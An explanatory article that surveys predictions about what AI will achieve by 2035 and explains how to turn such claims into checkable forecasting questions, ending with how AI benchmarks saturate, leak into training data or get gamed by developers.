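# Forecasting what AI will have achieved by 2035, and why such predictions are hard to check

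## What AI leaders and researchers predict for 2035

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some date, and what will follow from it. Company executives, academic researchers, governments, and amateur and professional forecasters all do it. Many of the best-known predictions from 2024 and 2025 extend to about 2035, probably simply because ten years is a round number.

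The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a prediction and the date by which it should come true. A forecast's *resolution* is the decision, at or after that date, about whether the event happened. A weather forecast has a horizon of a few days, and then anyone with a rain gauge can check whether it was right. A claim about AI in 2035 has a horizon of about a decade, and often nobody has said how to judge whether it came true.

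### Sam Altman on superintelligence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote, "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence," in *Ten years*, a post of 11 December 2025 for the company's tenth anniversary. *Superintelligence* usually means AI that far exceeds the best people in almost every cognitive field. The post doesn't define the term, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* quotes an earlier OpenAI definition of it as AI "vastly smarter than humans".

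Altman expects the future to feel weird, but in the same paragraph he predicts that "daily life and the things we care most about will change very little", at least "in some sense". He also predicts that "in some other sense" people in 2035 will be able to do things that he thinks nobody can easily imagine now. It is hard to think of a 2035 in which both of these predictions would turn out wrong.

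The sentence about superintelligence is much more definite, but it is still ambiguous. "We" nearly always means OpenAI in the rest of the post, so on a strict reading the claim fails if a rival builds superintelligence and OpenAI does not. The claim is also only about building a system, which is far from selling it or having anyone outside the laboratory use it.

Fifteen months earlier, Altman (2024) had given a looser date in *The Intelligence Age*. "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)," he wrote, adding that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is almost fourteen. Counted from the post's date, 23 September 2024, those periods end in March 2030 and June 2038, while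 4,000 days would end in September 2035. Altman committed to a decade only in the later post.

Altman's other remarks about 2035 are vivid but commit him to very little. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also wrote that he expects the decade to be "wildly different" from every earlier period. In August 2025, Fortune reported that he had told an interviewer that a student graduating in 2035 "could very well be leaving on a mission to explore the solar system", if students still go to college at all. Because he said only that this "could very well" happen, his claim would remain defensible even if no graduate left on such a mission.

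Altman's standard for superintelligence also changes. In September 2025 he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that people cannot make on their own, and that this would start to feel like "something we could properly call superintelligence" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). A handful of discoveries in mathematics might meet that standard, but they would not show that AI is vastly smarter than people at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

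"The singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer follow or control it. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said in July 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that the term has no agreed threshold or set date, which presumably explains how Altman could make both statements.

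### Other voices on the coming decade

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would enable biology and medicine to make in 5 to 10 years "the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over the next 50 to 100 (quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the advances he has in mind, including preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. AI for Less Suffering, an online catalogue of claims about AI, adds his remark that doubling life expectancy to 150 would be "on trend".

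Amodei's prediction of a compressed century of biology has no fixed date, though it is easy to read as a prediction for the mid-2030s. The five to ten years he allows for it begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means something like a country full of geniuses running in a data centre. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI was perhaps one or two years away but could be "considerably further out". The compressed century is due between 2032 and 2037 if powerful AI arrives in 2027, but none of it is due by 2035 if powerful AI arrives in 2033.

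Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. He defines it strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. In August 2025 he expected it "maybe in the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that", which means between 2030 and 2035. He also expected the change it brings to be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". By October 2026 he had shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026).

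His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower threshold, "Minimal AGI", meaning roughly an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Legg is unusual in giving a probability. Digg reported his provisional estimate of a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026).

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has since left, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was still about a decade away. His estimate matched the far end of the range Hassabis had given two months earlier, but people took it as a cautious view. Listeners who thought Hassabis was an optimist and Karpathy a sceptic were responding partly to tone.

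The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally with all of these predictions. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. It argues that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades because firms, professions and laws change slowly, however fast the software improves.

### What the words mean

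Some of the disagreement among these people comes from how they define artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, collects the definitions in use. Language models wrote most of the draft, and the human researchers directed and checked it. OpenAI's charter sets the bar for AGI at most economically valuable work. Some forecasters require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score AI against a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%.

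The RAND report uses "high-level machine intelligence," a standard term in surveys of AI researchers, in two very different ways. In one chapter it means AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, but in the summary it means machines that outperform people at every task.

Unlike the other terms, *transformative AI* describes an effect. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, introduced it in 2016 for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. No laboratory test could establish that an AI is transformative, because the definition depends on what happens outside the laboratory. A fairly ordinary system might meet it if enough people reorganised their work around that system, whereas a superintelligence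 that never left its developer's building would not.

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, where machines outperform people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor", where machines can do every job. The two outcomes seem similar, but the dates are 69 years apart. Users of Metaculus, a website where people submit and update forecasts, had a median of about 2033 for AGI in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues note that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions.

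### Capability, use and society

Definitions cause only part of the confusion. A claim about AI in 2035 may be about what AI can do (capability), how widely people use it (use) or how much economies and institutions have changed as a result (society). Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when it starts to transform society. In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both can be right because the first prediction is about capability and the second is about society.

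Altman's own statements make more sense when claims about capability, such as "almost certain to build superintelligence", are separated from claims about society, such as "daily life ... will change very little". In August 2026 he told one interviewer that OpenAI would probably declare AGI internally by December, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), and told another that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" (Wright, *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*, 2026). The second remark was about use. He said that people keep buying from the same companies and want to keep using their tools in the same way, so the economy has "so much inertia". In September he returned to capability, saying that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

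The other speakers' predictions also concern capability, use or society. Hassabis addresses capability when he gives dates for AGI and society when he draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Legg and Karpathy discuss capability. Amodei assumes the capability and predicts the results of using it in biomedical research, where people still have to run experiments and enrol patients in trials. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about use and society, as do the economists who forecast growth over the next ten years.

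So the superintelligence Altman predicts could exist in 2035 while firms are still working out how to use it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The history of electricity gives their view some support, since productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed its first adoption by two to four decades. But software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that almost 49% of US adults now use AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. That is quick, though using a chatbot can mean only asking it for a recipe.

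The remaining dispute is whether very capable AI would shorten the delay by helping with its own adoption. Electric motors could not redesign factories around themselves. If AI can do the equivalent, past delays are a poor guide, and Amodei's forecast for biology becomes much easier to believe. If hospitals, regulators and habits set the pace regardless, 2035 could still be fairly familiar even if every capability forecast above is correct. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, reach very different conclusions even when they agree on terms.

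### What the LEAP panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers a broader view than AI company executives, who are a small group with a large stake in the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting, has surveyed the panel repeatedly since June 2025. When the institute introduced it, the panel had more than 300 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters.

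A *superforecaster* is someone who was unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The questions in those tournaments were mostly about events due within a year or so. It is still unclear whether the skill carries over to forecasts ten or twenty years ahead.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports answers that the panel gave between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert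 gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their 50% date is 2047.

The "if" is easy to drop, and it changes the numbers. A 25% chance by 2039, given an 80% chance of its happening at all, is about a 20% chance outright, and the figure for 2035 must be lower still. For the outright chance to reach one half, the conditional one has to reach 62.5%, which puts the date somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Medians taken across a group of people do not multiply exactly, so these are rough.)

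This contradicts Altman less than it appears to. Because of the word "every", a single occupation that AI can't yet do is enough to delay the milestone. The conditions about sale and cost also exclude anything a company keeps to itself, so an AGI that OpenAI declares internally would not count. The panel's other capability question is much narrower, and the predicted dates are much nearer. It concerns when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

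The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The top two levels together also come to 35%, which is the chance of an effect at least on the scale of agriculture, close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. The same experts gave AGI by 2039 a chance of only roughly 20%, though the gap may be smaller because the first figure is an average and the second rests on medians. Still, many of these experts apparently think AI could remake society before it beats strong professionals at every desk job, while most discussion of AGI assumes the opposite order.

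### Forecasts, scenarios, targets and promises

The panel's forecasts state what will happen, by when, and how likely it is. Much else that people say about 2035 falls short of this, most often because they say only that something "may" happen. For example, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the next year. That claim would not be proved false if no such AI arrived in 2027.

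A scenario describes one way that events might unfold, usually in more detail than anyone could predict. In *AI 2027*, the best-known example in AI, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrate the next few years period by period and give two endings. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely if the remaining probability is spread thinly over decades. In their introduction, they also make an actual forecast, covering almost exactly the decade to 2035, that the impact of superhuman AI will be enormous, "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution".

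A target is something an organisation means to bring about. China's official goal for 2035 is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". Pan Yigang (2026), in *2035，“All in AI”的猜想*, a commentary in the newspaper Zhejiang Daily, cites it as part of the government's "AI+" programme. If the government misses this target, its policy will have fallen short, but it won't necessarily have misjudged the future. Amodei's figure of 20% annual growth in the developing world is also a target, although commentators sometimes treat it as a prediction. In the passage that AI for Less Suffering quotes, he calls it "a dream scenario" and "perhaps a goal to aim for".

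A promise also binds the person who makes it. OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is close to a promise. Company leaders easily move between forecasts, intentions and promises because they are predicting their own work. OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and in August its chief scientist announced that an unreleased model called Astra had met that goal. The company set the goal, built the system and judged the result itself. When Altman says that "we" are almost certain to build superintelligence, he is both making a forecast and stating an intention, and his listeners cannot tell how much of his confidence comes from each.

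The table sets the main claims side by side. A dash means that the speaker gave nothing.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Type | Deadline | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Sept 2024 | Superintelligence "possible" in "a few thousand days" | Forecast, capability | — | — |
| Amodei | Oct 2024 | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10, once powerful AI exists | Forecast, results of use | — | — |
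| Narayanan and Kapoor | Apr 2025 | Large effects of AI take decades | Forecast, use and society | — | — |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Apr 2025 | Impact greater than the Industrial Revolution's | Forecast (with a scenario), society | Apr 2035 | — |
| Hassabis | Aug 2025 | AGI "maybe" in five to ten years | Forecast, capability | 2030–2035 | — |
| Karpathy | Oct 2025 | AGI about a decade away | Forecast, capability | About 2035 | — |
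| Chinese government | 2025 | A new stage of intelligent economy and society | Target, use and society | 2035 | — |
| Altman | Dec 2025 | "Almost certain" to build superintelligence | Forecast, capability | Dec 2035 | — |
| Altman | Dec 2025 | Daily life changes "very little", "in some sense" | Forecast, society | 2035 | — |
| LEAP experts (median) | Apr–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | Forecast, capability with a cost limit | 2039; 2050 | 25%; 50% (both if it happens before 2100, itself 80%) |
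| Legg | Nov 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Forecast, capability | Before 2028 | 65% |

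## Turning a prediction into a question with an answer

Most of the claims in the table above are too vague to check. Altman's has a deadline but no definition of superintelligence, and Hassabis's "maybe" is consistent with almost any outcome. The first step in checking such a claim is to choose an observable event to stand for it, which forecasters call *operationalisation*. The next is to write *resolution criteria*, the conditions and sources for deciding whether the event happened.

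### From a claim to a question

"Will Waymo expand to London?" is an example from FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide by a company that builds AI forecasting tools. Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its expansion sounds like a simple fact, but turning it into a usable question takes six steps:

1. Choose the event. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and FutureSearch points out that these come months apart. Suppose the writer chooses paying passengers.
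2. Set a threshold. A single paid trip by a journalist would count unless the writer asks for more, say 1,000 paid trips with nobody in the driver's seat.
3. Set a deadline, and say whether the trips only have to happen by then or whether someone also has to report them by then.
4. Name the source of evidence, such as a regulator's published trip counts.
5. Say what happens if the source disappears or contradicts another one. The writer can name a second source or a judge, or can annul the question, which means cancelling it without scoring anyone.
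6. Ask each forecaster for a probability, as a number.

Each question should cover one event. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, forecast that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue in the US and would affect the 2026 election results. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* graded the forecast only "partial" because the opposition did become a campaign issue but the effect on results was missing. Splitting the forecast into two questions would have given each part a clear answer.

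If the predicted event is a test score, the criteria also have to specify the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different setup, which kept the model's reasoning between requests so it could reuse earlier work. The answer to "Will any model score 90% in 2026?" could therefore depend on which setup counts. "Better than humans" is also ambiguous. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* used the median number of moves among members of the public who finished a level as its human standard, which is far below what the best human player could do.

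Decision analysts use the *clairvoyance test* as a quick check for all this. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future, including every published figure, could answer it without asking what the writer meant. The original Waymo question fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "expand" means, but the rewritten one passes.

A question can pass the test and still be impossible to resolve. A clairvoyant would know about an AI that a company kept secret, but nobody else could resolve a question about it. The test helps the writer find ambiguity, but the writer also has to make sure that the evidence will be public.

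### Words that make a forecast uncheckable

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser gives examples of old long-range forecasts that people can now judge and others that they can't. Among those that are easy to check, a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, a 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars at 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and a 1980 forecast had the world's population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The carbon dioxide forecast was about 10 parts per million too high, and the population forecast was about 0.2 billion too high.

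A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." It gives dates but doesn't specify how accurate a weather forecast has to be, or how many days ahead, to count as "reliable". Another 1964 forecast promised a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1983 forecast said that large corporate farms would not make up a "significant number" of farms by 2000, but gave no figure for "large" or "significant".

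These forecasts are hard to check because they use words of degree, such as "high-IQ" or "superintelligence", without giving a scale. The closest precedent for today's claims is a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

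A forecast's verb can also leave its timing unclear. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Researchers whom Muehlhauser had commissioned to check such forecasts read it as a prediction of when those antennas would first be in place. The researchers found that the antennas were in place by 1972 and marked the forecast wrong by 13 years, though it reads more naturally as a description of 1985, which was presumably accurate. Anyone writing a question about 2035 has to specify whether something must be true in that year or must first become true by then.

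Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if good data is lacking. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers found two sources, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, they found figures for other years but none for 2000.

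Words for confidence can also be misread. In 1961 the US military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against, or a 25% chance. Kennedy never heard the number and took the phrase as much more encouraging.

Scoring a forecast means comparing a probability with what happened. Someone who said "likely" can claim afterwards to have meant 55% or 95%, which deserve very different scores. A long list of predictions can't be scored without probabilities either. Muehlhauser points out that if half of them came true, the record is excellent for a forecaster who gave each one 50% and poor for a forecaster who gave each one 90%.

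"Could" is vaguer than "likely" because it can describe a probability of 1% or 99%. Altman's "almost certain" is more precise than either. The official scale for American intelligence analysts defines that phrase as 95% to 99%, but Altman didn't say what number he had in mind.

### Superintelligence by 2035 as three questions

One way to make Altman's claim checkable is to write separate questions about capability, use and social effect. The thresholds below are examples, and other choices could be reasonable.

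| | Capability | Use | Social effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | One AI system does better work than leading specialists in nearly every field | US firms let AI take final decisions without a person's approval | Far fewer Americans have jobs |
| Threshold | Independent specialists, judging blind, prefer the AI's work in 75% of comparisons, in at least 18 of 20 fields on a list from 2026 | At least 25% of firms with ten or more employees do so in hiring, pricing or purchasing | The employment rate for ages 25 to 54 averages below 70% |
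| Deadline | Tests finish by 11 December 2035 | November 2035 | Calendar year 2035 |
| Source | Public report by a named testing body with no ties to AI companies | A survey with funding and wording fixed in 2026 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| If the source fails | A second named testing body, then annulment | An official survey with an equivalent question, then annulment | The Census Bureau's American Community Survey, then annulment |
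| Probability | A number from each forecaster | A number from each forecaster | A number from each forecaster |

The threshold in the capability question is 75% of comparisons rather than a bare majority, because superintelligence usually means AI that *far* exceeds the best people. The 20 fields should include work without an answer key, such as running a hospital ward or negotiating a contract. A system from any developer counts, but if the testers record who built it, readers can also check whether Altman was right if "we" strictly means OpenAI. If nobody runs the tests, the question is annulled rather than answered "no", because a missing test is no evidence about the system. The question would miss a superintelligence whose owner never lets outsiders test it, even though that system would satisfy Altman's sentence.

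The use question is about whether firms defer to a machine. Firms presumably won't let a machine make the final decision if they think it is worse than their own staff, although some might if it were cheap enough.

The social question went through the most changes. An obvious first draft, "Will AI put a quarter of Americans out of work?", fails the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant who knows who has a job in 2035 still doesn't know who would have had one without AI. The final version therefore leaves out the cause, which means a depression could produce a "yes". The age limits prevent retirement among an ageing population from doing the same. The question uses an average for the whole year because the employment rate for this age group, which was about 80% in 2025, dipped just below 70% in April 2020, during the pandemic.

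The social question tests what many listeners take the word "superintelligence" to imply. Altman predicted that daily life would change very little, so a "no" wouldn't count against him.

Suppose that in 2034 an AI wins in 19 of the 20 fields. Insurers refuse to cover firms whose AI acts without a person's signature, so only 9% of firms allow this, and employment stands at 78%. The capability question resolves "yes" and the other two "no". Altman would be right about what AI can do, though the change in everyday life might not be obvious at first.

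Alternatively, no system might win in more than 14 fields, but AI might be cheap and good enough that 40% of firms hand decisions over to it and employment falls to 66%. The answers would then be "no", "yes" and "yes". A newspaper could accurately report that superintelligence had not arrived, even though some of its readers had lost their jobs to less capable AI.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

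Metaculus users have been forecasting two well-known versions of this kind of question since 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January of that year. To resolve it, a single "unified" system has to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize.
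- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- Learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), by February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as reportedly met, with only the video game left. That count is generous because it combines results from different systems, GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT, whereas the question requires one system to do everything. GPT-4 had also almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams.

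The limit of ten exams has probably become the least practical condition. It made some sense in 2020, but a developer who trains a model on much of the public internet will exceed it without trying. The Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019, and a separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The AGI question can still be resolved because it only requires a test of the same type, but someone now has to decide which tests are similar enough. The date also depends partly on when somebody tries *Montezuma's Revenge* under the right conditions, which companies have little financial reason to do.

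The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August 2020. According to the copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges trying to identify it as a machine. The criteria also include assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions, using a suitable robot body. Finally, the system must score at least 90% on both MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and interview-level programming problems from a test called APPS.

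The exam questions quickly became outdated, and by 2025 the best models were already scoring around 90% on MMLU. The Turing test has become outdated for a stranger reason. Developers now train their assistants to say that they are AI, so a company would have to override that behavior to pass the test. The model car criterion has also needed updating, and it now links to an archived copy of the kit publisher's page.

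Both questions were still open in mid-2026. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was then September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for general AI had moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026, before falling back to November 2030.

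Critics say the criteria are too easy to meet. The Effective Altruism Forum post *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* argues that a developer could fine-tune one existing model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would meet the question's wording for a unified system without being general in any interesting sense. Longterm Wiki cautions that a system could meet every criterion of the stricter question and still be unable to replace a worker. Traders on the Manifold betting market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the stricter question would turn out too weak, though only seven people took part.

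The criteria are also too strict. An AI that did all the world's desk work but couldn't assemble a model Ferrari would not meet them.

### Easy to resolve or close to the meaning

The Metaculus questions use narrow events because people can check them, but the narrower the event, the more easily its outcome can fail to answer what people wanted to know. Dropping the criteria doesn't help. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) ends with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this forecast comes with no definition, so it is unclear how anyone will grade it. The same list includes a forecast that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents, which anyone will be able to check but which has very little to do with AGI.

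Some question writers ask whether a company will claim an achievement instead of whether it has achieved it. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved "no" without difficulty. The same question about GPT-6 Astra would have been hard to resolve. At the launch in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It is unclear whether that counts as a claim by OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* reported that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

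Forecasters can also describe a whole state of the world and have a panel judge how well it matches reality. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the slow scenario comes close to AGI. Someone who expected much less progress had no accurate option.

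The institute also asked its forecasters what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. A forecaster who is sure that 30% will choose "rapid" should answer 30, which is a prediction about votes, not a 30% chance of rapid progress. A critic raised this as a possible error in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The institute had already agreed to correct a related problem. It had reported the numbers as the chances of each scenario happening, when the question was only about which scenario would fit best.

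### Asking several imperfect questions

No single question does everything, so a natural remedy is to ask several whose faults differ. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which ones are worth asking. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues held structured interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who came up with 75 questions whose answers would change their minds about the risks of AI. The researchers then estimated how much a forecaster would learn from each answer about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. This is a better way to choose questions than picking whatever is easy to measure, but it took 24 interviews, and the result depends on the experts' views about what matters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good stand-ins for such long-run outcomes as elusive.

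Someone also has to combine the answers. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and only "yes" to all and "no" to all are easy to interpret. In the other six, each side can point to at least one question it got right. A writer can prevent some of these disputes by stating how much each question counts before collecting forecasts, though few readers will remember the weights in 2035.

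Extra questions also add less than they seem to if their answers are correlated. MMLU and APPS are both written tests, and a model that does well on one will probably do well on the other, so they are closer to one criterion than two.

Questions about what happens after AGI also attract far fewer forecasters. By mid-2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the stricter Metaculus question. Only 35 had forecast world economic growth five years after AGI (median 7.4% a year), and 28 had forecast the share of Americans in work at that point (median 39.7%). Those questions are arguably more important, but the five-year period can't start until somebody decides that AGI has arrived.

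### Language models as question writers

Writing criteria by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used one model to draft three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, with a deadline, a source and a format for the answer. One draft asked who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 and named the parliament's official announcement as the source. A second model rejected 60% of the drafts, most often because the article didn't settle the answer unambiguously. Over 40% of the selected questions gave away their own answers. Questions about 2035 can't give away answers that don't exist yet, but they can still be ambiguous.

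Models that can search the web and check each other's drafts do much better. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after removing duplicates and any that other AI agents found ambiguous, poor or hard to resolve. In earlier trials without web search, the models had invented sources. An expert checked a random 100 of the remaining questions and found three that needed annulling. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the system's questions need annulling, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

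That is impressive, but it doesn't yet show that the models are better than people. The check covered only 100 questions, so the true rate could be as high as 8.4%. Other expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (about 8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The researchers work for FutureSearch, which has an interest in the result.

All of these questions were due to be resolved within about three months, and most concerned politics, economics, court cases or the weather. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose using AI tools to turn vague predictions about the middle of the century into dated, measurable statements, but they have not tested this.

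All three annulled questions failed because data were missing, a problem that longer deadlines may worsen. In two cases the model had named a source that didn't publish the required figures, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. So outside events cut off the source for one question in 100 within about three months. If sources kept failing at that rate, roughly 30% of questions written now would lose theirs by the end of 2035. A single case is far too little to estimate a rate from, and shutdowns end, but agencies also close and companies stop publishing. A model that drafts a question about 2035 has to name a source that will still exist in nine years, and neither study tested whether models can do this.

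## Why tests of AI ability rarely last ten years

Many forecasting questions about AI rely on an existing test because somebody already publishes its scores. For such a question to work in 2035, somebody must still be running the test, and a given score must still mean roughly what it meant when people made their forecasts. The stricter Metaculus question on AGI shows the risk, since its exam questions were out of date within about five years.

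### How tests wear out

The most common problem is *saturation*, when the best systems solve almost everything on a test and a far better system can't score much higher. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI tests often saturate within two years of release, and it can happen much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people take on the same tasks. In January 2026 it increased its stock of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

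Test items also leak into training data, which is called *contamination*. SWE-bench Verified asked models to fix 500 real problems in public software projects, so the solutions were online from the start. OpenAI helped launch the test in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaks raise scores and faulty checks lower them, so two models with the same score might differ a good deal in ability.

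Developers can also optimise for a test. In April 2025 Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbot answers. That version ranked second, while the one Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

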